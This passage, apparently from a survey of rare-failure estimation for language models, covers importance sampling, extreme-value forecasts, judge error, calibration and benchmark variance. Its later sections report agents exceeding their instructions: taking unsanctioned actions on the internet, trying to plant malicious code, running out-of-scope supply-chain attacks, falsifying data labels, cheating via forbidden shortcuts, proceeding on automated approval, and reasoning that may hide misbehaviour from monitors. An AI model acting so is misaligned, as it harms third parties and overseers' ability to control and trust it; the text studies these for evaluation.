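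Real savings are smaller because a copy cannot match all the original's failures so closely. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 0.01%. They could check estimates only down to about that level because their reference was a direct count from 10,000 responses, which averages one failure at a rate of 0.01%. They also excluded from the comparison any request with a direct count of zero. Some of their estimates for individual requests are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which is too small for any direct count to confirm.

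To test their method on much rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate accurately, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in a short response. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation needed to prepare the modified copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an older model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is imprecise, but enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion. The surrogate signal that guided the search closely fitted these events, and a developer may not have an equally good signal for a complicated failure.

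An alternative to importance sampling is to search for rare responses by repeatedly making small changes to existing ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and describes the field as "still in its infancy". Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, report that this approach found no examples of events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵ in their tests.

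Squared error is a poor way to compare such methods because it barely penalizes mistakes in probabilities near zero or overconfidence near 100%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scoring rules for probabilities this small.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on prompts that the evaluator already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They first measure the probability p that each test prompt leads to the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if no test response fails, because a prompt with a 1% chance of failure is riskier than one with a 0.001% chance.

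The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that among the riskiest prompts, the share with a score above s follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share of prompts above s) = a × s + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer prompts. In this invented example, a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows. The score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer, and they assume that this trend continues.

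| Rarity of prompt | Score | Probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| One in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| One in 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

This method works only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, the line stays straight beyond the tested range, and the ten highest scores are representative of the riskiest prompts in use.

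Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, using generated prompts that asked about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of failure among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

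The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast could therefore be badly wrong. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed response, because that takes little compute, but a harmful response can take many other forms. A smaller test sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would lead to a failure more than half the time.

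A low risk on every prompt does not guarantee a low total risk. For n prompts with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ and one response to each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 500,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is over 99%. Jones and colleagues forecast this probability from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

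Angell and colleagues combined the two methods by using importance sampling to measure each prompt's risk. They used a random 30% of 7,725 rewritten versions of the harmful requests to successfully predict the worst risks in the other 70%. This test was easier than real use because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and most prompts in it probably had close paraphrases in the first.

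### Training models to fail predictably

Extreme value forecasts can do worse on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested eleven language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for every model.

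They trace the error to several sources. The highest test scores vary by chance, and the true trend may not be a straight line. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that occurs in use. For example, suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help.

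Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group and a large one, forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They discard adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk, which makes training less likely to improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous.

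In a game in which the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Training that only lowered the risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. The first method also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training for low risk did. In a simple navigation task with rare traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did about as well.

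The gain was smaller on toxic user prompts. For Qwen3-0.6B, with a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible, squared error fell by a median factor of 3.3, which makes a typical error about 1.8 times smaller. The training can correct only forecast errors that show up in its own prompts, so a kind of prompt missing from both training and testing could probably still cause an unexpected failure.

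### Estimating from responses alone

Importance sampling requires the model's token probabilities, which customers of commercial models usually can't get in full. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, which needs only prompts and responses. It draws prompts from a fixed random distribution, scores how severe each response is, and keeps the share of prompts with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts to find others whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats the process with a higher cut-off.

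The probability of reaching the final level is the product of the shares of prompts that pass from each stage to the next. If 10% of prompts pass the first cut-off, 10% of those pass the second and 30% of those reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Each share is large enough to measure with a small sample. Eshra and colleagues produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, for ten open models and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

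They studied two kinds of failure, extremely long responses and endless repetition, and tested the two commercial models only for long responses. Length makes the method easy to apply because a response can be closer to or further from the limit. Yang and colleagues point out that many serious failures have no such scale, since an agent has either deleted important data or it hasn't. The prompts are also random combinations of tokens instead of questions from users, and the estimates changed substantially with the distribution used to generate the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their results should not be read as estimates of how often these failures happen in actual use.

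### Judges that err more often than the model fails

Someone or something has to decide which responses are failures, and errors in that decision can be more common than the failures themselves. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and f its false alarm rate on acceptable responses, the measured rate is

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the model fails once in 100,000 responses, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses. The measured failure rate is then about 0.101%, roughly a hundred times the true rate, and more than 99% of the flagged responses are acceptable. Most evaluators would accept a judge this accurate for ordinary tasks.

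Subtracting the false-alarm rate f from the measured rate works only if the evaluator knows f very precisely. By the 3/n rule, showing that f is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 responses reliably labeled acceptable, with no false alarms among them. Checking the flagged responses by hand takes much less work. A million responses from this model would produce about 1,009 flags, of which 9 would be real failures. Hand-checking removes the false alarms but does not recover failures that the judge missed.

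Importance sampling can make false alarms more damaging. In the example with failures A and B, real failures have weights of 0.001 or less because the copy produces them much more often than the original. Acceptable responses are slightly less common in the copy, so their average weight is about 1.2. One false alarm among 1,000 responses would therefore add about 0.12 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%. More samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags the original model's responses.

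Judge errors could also explain some of the results from repeated sampling. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge with a false alarm rate of 0.01% would mark 63% of requests as failures even if the model never gave a harmful response. The judge seems to have been more accurate than this, since it flagged responses to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common for every request and model, their rate could be at most about 0.002%, and they could explain at most 17.9 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But the models write differently, so the judge may make more mistakes with some than with others. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are a possible source of error.

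Yang et al. and Reichherzer et al. avoided this problem by using failures that a program can check, such as the presence of a token or insecure code. Their results show how well the statistics work when the judging is reliable. Subtle medical errors are harder to judge reliably.

### Test prompts that differ from real use

A precise estimate of the failure rate on one set of prompts can be far from the rate on another. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on one kind of prompt and never on others. If that kind makes up 0.01% of the test and 1% of real use, the failure rate is one in a million on the test and one in 10,000 in real use. An evaluator who knows the real proportions can correct for this, but those proportions keep changing as new users and applications appear.

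Small changes in wording also affect the estimated failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewrites of almost every harmful request, and the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low rate for the request in general.

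People who want a model to fail also make its failure rate harder to estimate, because they change their prompts in response to its outputs. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on this or any other shift in the kind of prompt. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test.

### Failures missing from the sample

A modified copy may fail often but rarely produce the original model's most common failure. In the earlier example, suppose the copy produces failure B once in 100,000 responses instead of 8% of the time. B's weight is then 0.00008 / 0.00001 = 8. About 99% of samples of 1,000 responses contain no B and give an estimate of around 0.002%, five times too low. In the rest, a single B raises the estimate to about 0.8%, eighty times too high. The estimates still average out to the true rate of 0.01%, but almost every one is far from it. Reaching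 a relative standard error of 10% would take about 6.4 million samples from this copy, compared with one million from the original model.

A missed failure is hard to detect from the sample. If B has not appeared, all the weights are similar and the estimate looks stable. Yang and colleagues likewise note that diagnostics based on observed weights cannot show that the copy covers failures nobody has seen.

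Reichherzer and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They used a series of versions of a model that fail more and more often. They count failures in one version, use its token probabilities to work out how quickly the failure rate changes along the series, and extend that trend to the version they want to measure:

ln(target rate) = ln(measured rate) − steps × slope

With a measured rate of 12%, a slope of 2 and a distance of four steps, the estimate is 0.12 × e⁻⁸, or 0.004%. For versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, with target rates as low as a few in 100,000.

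They also applied importance sampling to the same responses. The table shows five of the 12 results for longer programs, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two are equal. The second column gives the share of failures in the direct count whose exact program also appeared among the sampled failures.

| Direct failure rate | Failures also in sample | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
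|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling was accurate when the sample contained the right failures and was off by a factor of 10 or more when it did not. Extrapolation avoided the largest errors but was less accurate when the sample had good coverage. It may also fail if the trend changes between the measured version and the target. The post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* claims that a related form of extrapolation significantly outperforms importance sampling, but these results suggest that the better choice depends on the failure. An evaluator usually can't tell in advance which method to use, since measuring coverage requires the compute-intensive direct count that both methods are meant to replace. Running both on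 the same responses takes little extra compute, and a large disagreement is a reason to distrust at least one of the estimates.

### Long reasoning traces

Importance sampling becomes harder as responses get longer, because a response's weight is a product over all its tokens:

weight = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_L/q_L)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each token, and L is the number of tokens. Small differences between p and q accumulate over the tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of about 5%. If the logarithm of the weight is roughly normally distributed, N samples are worth only about N × exp(−0.0025 × L) equally weighted ones. A thousand samples are worth about 880 at 50 tokens and 82 at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the formula gives practically zero,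 so one or two enormous weights would determine the estimate.

Angell and colleagues describe, but did not test, a way to apply their method to reasoning models. The judge would evaluate only the final answer, but the weight would include every token of the reasoning, so differences would still accumulate.

Liu and colleagues' method avoids these ratios by sampling only from the original model. It generates many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose there are eight unfinished responses with a weight of 1/8 each, and one seems likely to end in failure. The method might replace that one with four copies weighing 1/32 each, and keep four of the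 other seven with a weight of 7/32 each. If one of the copies ends in failure and no other response does, the estimated failure rate is 1/32.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the program groups the responses, though poor grouping makes it less precise. They use the model's internal activity to predict how an unfinished response will end. In a long reasoning trace, that signal would have to be informative well before the answer appears, or the program would copy the wrong responses.

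There is little direct evidence on reasoning models. Angell and colleagues used only models that answer without extended reasoning, and Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 with responses of up to 50 tokens. The Claude 3 and 3.5 models in the forecasting study also did not reason at length. Reichherzer and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length, but they measured short code completions. The toxic-prompt test by Schwarzer and Niekum depended only on how a response began. Eshra and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can both reason before answering, but measured output length, not whether the answers were wrong or harmful.

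Direct sampling works for reasoning models without any of these assumptions, but it requires a lot of compute. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million requires three million failure-free trials, which is 30 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per response.

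## Confident errors and failure rates in current models

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still make serious mistakes with high confidence. Suppose it answers 100,000 questions with 99.9% confidence and gets 99.9% of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it makes 100 confident errors. Those errors could be its answers to every question about a particular drug.

In a 100,000-answer test, 100 wrong answers given with 100% confidence would add at most 0.001 to the ECE. Calibration also does not measure how harmful an error is. A model that errs only on film trivia can have the same ECE as one that errs only on drug doses.

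### Counting confident errors

The simplest additional measure is the number of wrong answers above a confidence threshold, but it can be divided by three totals. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It assigns more than 90% confidence to 400 of the answers, and 20 of those are wrong. The confident errors are 2% of all answers, 10% of the wrong answers and 5% of the confident answers. Someone who acts only on confident answers needs the last figure. The 10% figure is the easiest to misread, because it would fall to 5% if the model made 200 more low-confidence errors.

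Guo and colleagues used that share to compare ways of correcting a model's confidence on five sets of factual questions. Their own method uses reinforcement learning with the same reward as RLCR. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number. Dividing by 3, for example, turns 95% into 73%.

| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers given with high confidence |
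|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Temperature scaling that varies with the input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Supervised training on confidence | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about half, but most wrong answers still had high confidence. Supervised training had a higher ECE than temperature scaling but produced far fewer high-confidence errors. An evaluator who chose between them by ECE would pick temperature scaling, the method that leaves more high-confidence errors.

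In a separate analysis of errors before and after the reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers with at most 50% confidence rose from 7.6% to 65.1%. After training, 3.9% still had more than 70% confidence, which leaves about 31% between the two thresholds. A user who acted on every answer above 50% confidence would therefore still act on about 35% of the wrong ones. The paper also gives 50% as the threshold for the last column of the table, but the 3.2% there is much closer to the 3.9% this analysis found above 70%, so the true threshold may be 70%. Both thresholds are far below the level that matters for extreme failures, and these results don't show how often the model is wrong when it is 99.9% confident.

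### Choosing when to answer

The right threshold depends on what an error costs. Suppose a correct answer gains 1, an error costs 9 and declining to answer gains nothing. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected value of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

which is positive only when p is above 90%. In general, if an error costs c times what a correct answer gains, the threshold is c / (1 + c). An error that costs 999 times as much requires 99.9% confidence. Declining can have a cost too. If passing a question to a person costs 0.5, the model should answer whenever 10p − 9 is above −0.5, which lowers the threshold to 85%.

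An evaluator can show the effect of every possible confidence threshold by plotting the error rate among answers above it against the share of questions answered. In an invented example, a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 questions, giving 99% confidence to 4,000 answers, 90% to 3,000, 70% to 2,000 and 40% to 1,000.

| Lowest confidence answered | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Total value if an error costs 9 |
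|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 1.0% | +3,600 |
| 90% | 70% | 4.9% | +3,600 |
| 70% | 90% | 10.4% | −400 |
| 40% | 100% | 15.4% | −5,400 |

Answers at exactly 90% neither gain nor lose, so the first two totals are equal. Answering everything gives the most correct answers but the worst total. The average error rate is a poor guide to the threshold. In the 70% row, the overall error rate is only 10.4%, but the answers added in that row are wrong 30% of the time and lower the total by 4,000.

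These thresholds work only if the model's confidence is accurate near them. If a model is right only 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, each such answer loses 1 point on average. Checking accuracy at a very high threshold takes a large test. Over 500 answers given with 99.9% confidence, a model that is really 99.9% accurate would make no errors 61% of the time, but a model with three times that error rate would still make none 22% of the time.

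In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it seemed to be going wrong. A correct answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore has the higher expected reward when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

or when p is below about 57%. After training, the marker triggered on 59% of test questions. The answers without it were 71.9% correct, compared with 47% of all answers. (The paper's other figures imply about 85% for the answers without the marker, so the improvement may be larger.) Either way, more than 10% of those answers were wrong, which is too many if an error costs nine times what a correct answer gains. The reward values partly explain this, because they set the threshold at 57%. Raising the penalty for an unmarked error from 2 to 13.5 would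 move the threshold to 90%.

### Factual errors in GPT-6 Astra

Most of the calibration results above come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's new flagship reasoning model, reports on hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI tested new models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra's responses contained factual errors substantially less often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. The gains were clearest when the models reasoned only briefly.

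Neither measure includes confidence, so the results don't show whether Astra expresses doubt in the answers it still gets wrong. OpenAI notes that the absolute error rates would not apply to ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were especially likely to produce errors. Selecting conversations this way can also distort the comparison between models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, but on different ones. On a test made only of questions that the first model got wrong, the second would look far more accurate. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, some of Astra's lead could come from this selection.

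OpenAI also tested whether the models would admit that they could not do something. It gave them tasks that normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message 10 times as often as Astra. That ratio could describe failure rates of 50% and 5%, or of 0.1% and 0.01%, which would mean very different things to a user.

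### Succeeding on every run

A model that sometimes solves a task may not solve it reliably. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises as k grows, while the chance that all k succeed falls. The second measure is the relevant one for a company that runs the same job every day. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

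*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 language models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involved everyday and professional software and took about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. The average success rate was about 24%. If every pair had this rate, only about 1% would have succeeded every time and 55% at least once, compared with the actual 12.5% and 35%. Reliability therefore varies widely between tasks, which the average success rate does not show.

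Three runs are too few to establish that a model is reliable on a task. A model with a 90% success rate would succeed on all three runs 73% of the time. The best model in the data, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 38.6% of runs, and current models would probably do better.

Lee attributes many of the failures to gradual drift. Failed runs used tools less like those in most successful runs of the same task, and the difference became clear only about three-quarters of the way through. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had drifted furthest by then would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. The unusual tools may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, since an agent whose first approach has failed will naturally try others. Restarting could help in either case, as long as drift predicts failure.

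An attacker may need an agent to fail only once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to redirect OpenAI's models with instructions hidden in the material they were working on. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, a 0.6% chance of success on each would be enough to produce the figure for Astra.

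### Weighting failures by severity

OpenAI simulated its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, by having each model write a new final turn for each of 54,218 past tasks. It used another model to flag misaligned behaviour and graded the failures by severity from 1 to 4, whereas a simple count would treat a misleading progress report and a deleted database as equal. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 means the behaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan.

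A weighted score multiplies the rate at each level by a weight for how bad that level is, then adds the results. The weights below are invented, and the rates come from OpenAI.

| Severity | Weight | GPT-5.6 Sol, flags per 100 tasks | GPT-6 Astra, flags per 100 tasks | Weighted, Sol | Weighted, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 19.46 | 13.62 | 19.5 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.135 | 0.063 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
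| 4 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 33 | 20 |

Astra has the lower score with any positive weights on the first two rows, because both of its rates are lower. But the rarest failures, in the last row, could still determine the result. Zero flags in 54,218 tasks are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.0055%, which at a weight of 10,000 would add as much as 55 points to either score.

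Some of the drop from 73 severity-3 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra could be a drop in detection. The monitor judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness left Astra with about 57% fewer flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

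### Unsanctioned actions in agent tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July in which agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs AISI had done with seven models (8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

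The rate was 8.2% overall but varied widely between models. The recorded actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the GPT-5.6 Sol run accounted for the other two.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible unless the agent went beyond the intended scope. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The usual confidence intervals require independent runs, so they understate the true uncertainty.

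AISI later built a simulation based on such incidents, in which other language models produced the response to every action and no real systems could be reached. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The filters were off here as well. The percentages are given without the number of runs, which greatly affects how precise they are. The rates for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, with intervals of 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, or equally 140 and 30 attacks in 480 runs each, with intervals of 25% to 33% and 4% to 9%.

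OpenAI gives different figures for Astra from AISI's tests before release. The behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The first rate is less than half of 29.2%, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference unless the higher figure came from very few runs. AISI may have used different scenarios, instructions or versions of the model.

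The next table collects the results with known denominators. The last two rows come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It measured how often a model falsified data labels in a simulated research task. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small counts.

| Test | Model | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
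| AISI, real internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| AISI, real internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| AISI, real internet | Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| AISI, simulation, internet not mentioned | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9.5–15.2% |
| AISI, simulation, internet ruled out | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1–1.4% |
| Apollo, falsified labels | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36.0% | 27.3–45.8% |
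| Apollo, falsified labels | GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.11–0.27% |

The change in instructions reduced Astra's rate about thirtyfold, a larger difference than most of those between models in the table. The lower rate still matters for an agent that performs thousands of tasks. Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when it had identified the reply as automated in its reasoning.

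### Why these are not deployment rates

GPT-5.6 Sol's measured failure rate varies widely with the test. It took unsanctioned action in 2.9% of its runs in the July incident and completed an attack in 6.3% of AISI's simulations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that it attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, with cheating defined as any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. When OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut beside extremely hard problems, the model pursued the shortcut 55.4% of the time. These figures come from different tasks and definitions, so none of them is the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

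Two models can rank differently on different tests. GPT-6 Astra never pursued the planted shortcut in OpenAI's test, but it completed more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation. OpenAI's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and Astra may have learned to recognize an obvious shortcut better than a less familiar way of exceeding its instructions. Astra also often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

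A rate in deployment depends on three quantities:

deployment rate = P(risky situation) × P(failure in that situation) × P(safeguards do not stop it)

The tests estimate only the middle term, and only for situations that the evaluators chose because failure seemed likely. If one task in 100,000 resembled AISI's simulation, the agent failed in 12% of those tasks, and the safeguards missed a tenth of the failures, there would be about one uncaught failure in 8 million tasks. The first and last of these three rates are invented, so the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

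Failure rates also depend on which records are counted. AISI investigated the July runs because an alert had revealed a problem, so the failure rate in those runs is probably higher than in a typical test. Anthropic searched a much larger collection after its models had reached real systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Four in 9.2 million can't be compared with 10 in 122, because most of the 9.2 million transcripts probably involved ordinary work with no reason to attack anything. Claude may also have missed some incidents.

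A more capable model can cause more damage on the rare occasions when it exceeds its instructions, even if its failure rate stays the same. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had permission to attack the network, and AISI had disabled their safeguards, so the test measured ability rather than obedience.

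None of these results can be traced to one type of reward. OpenAI attributes Astra's improved behaviour to changes throughout its training, from the data used before reinforcement learning to the grading during it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 also differ from Astra in much more than their rewards. Isolating the reward's effect would require testing two versions of the same model on the same agent tasks, with only the reward differing between them, as in the comparison of RLVR and RLCR.

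## Whether a higher score is a real difference

Comparing two versions of a model is useful only if the difference between their scores is real. A score can rise by chance. It can also rise because the model had more attempts or a better prompt, because its training data contained the test questions, or because it learned to write its answers where the scoring program looks for them. Each of these causes has a test, and most of the tests need no further training.

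### Chance

If a model has probability p of solving each of n problems, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points, for one run on 30 problems at 50% accuracy. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so one model could lead by 20 points, or six problems, without being any better. On 500 problems, the standard error of one score is about 2 points.

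Averaging repeated runs reduces only part of this error. Suppose a model always solves 15 of the 30 problems and never solves the other 15. It scores 50% on every run, but could easily score 40% or 60% on 30 other problems from the same source. If the model instead has a 50% chance of solving each problem, all the uncertainty comes from the sampled responses, and averaging ten runs reduces it from 9 points to 3.

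Real models fall between these extremes. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample responses. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs, although no AIME standard deviation in their final results is above 8.9.

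One of those results is for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, it averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The formula gives 8.3 points at this accuracy. The squares of independent errors add, so the choice of problems contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 points to 1.5 but does not reduce the 7 points from the choice of problems. Two models tested on the same problems share much of that error, since a hard set lowers both scores.

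Choosing the best of several results biases the score upward. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model once each, and the scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the highest score will on average be about 7 points above that version's true accuracy.

Settings that papers often don't report had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Moving one 1.5-billion-parameter model between five computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs. Chance probably explains part of that change, because with ten runs per cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five clusters would typically differ by about 4 points.

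### Unequal attempts, prompts and response lengths

Some papers compare models that had different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model solves each problem 40% of the time. Its average score is 40%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A paper that gave the second figure for a trained model and the first for its base model would report a 52-point gain even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues describe such mismatches as a recurring pattern in the literature.

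They re-tested published models with the same answer checker, related prompts and matched sampling limits, and averaged the results of 32 single attempts per problem. The table shows seven of their 14 comparisons.

| Model | Test | Published score | Re-tested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.70% | 30.94% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.33% | 31.46% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.10% | 38.54% |
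| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.00% | 51.56% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 33.33% | 33.85% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.29% | 85.70% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AMC 2023 | 89.00% | 93.59% |

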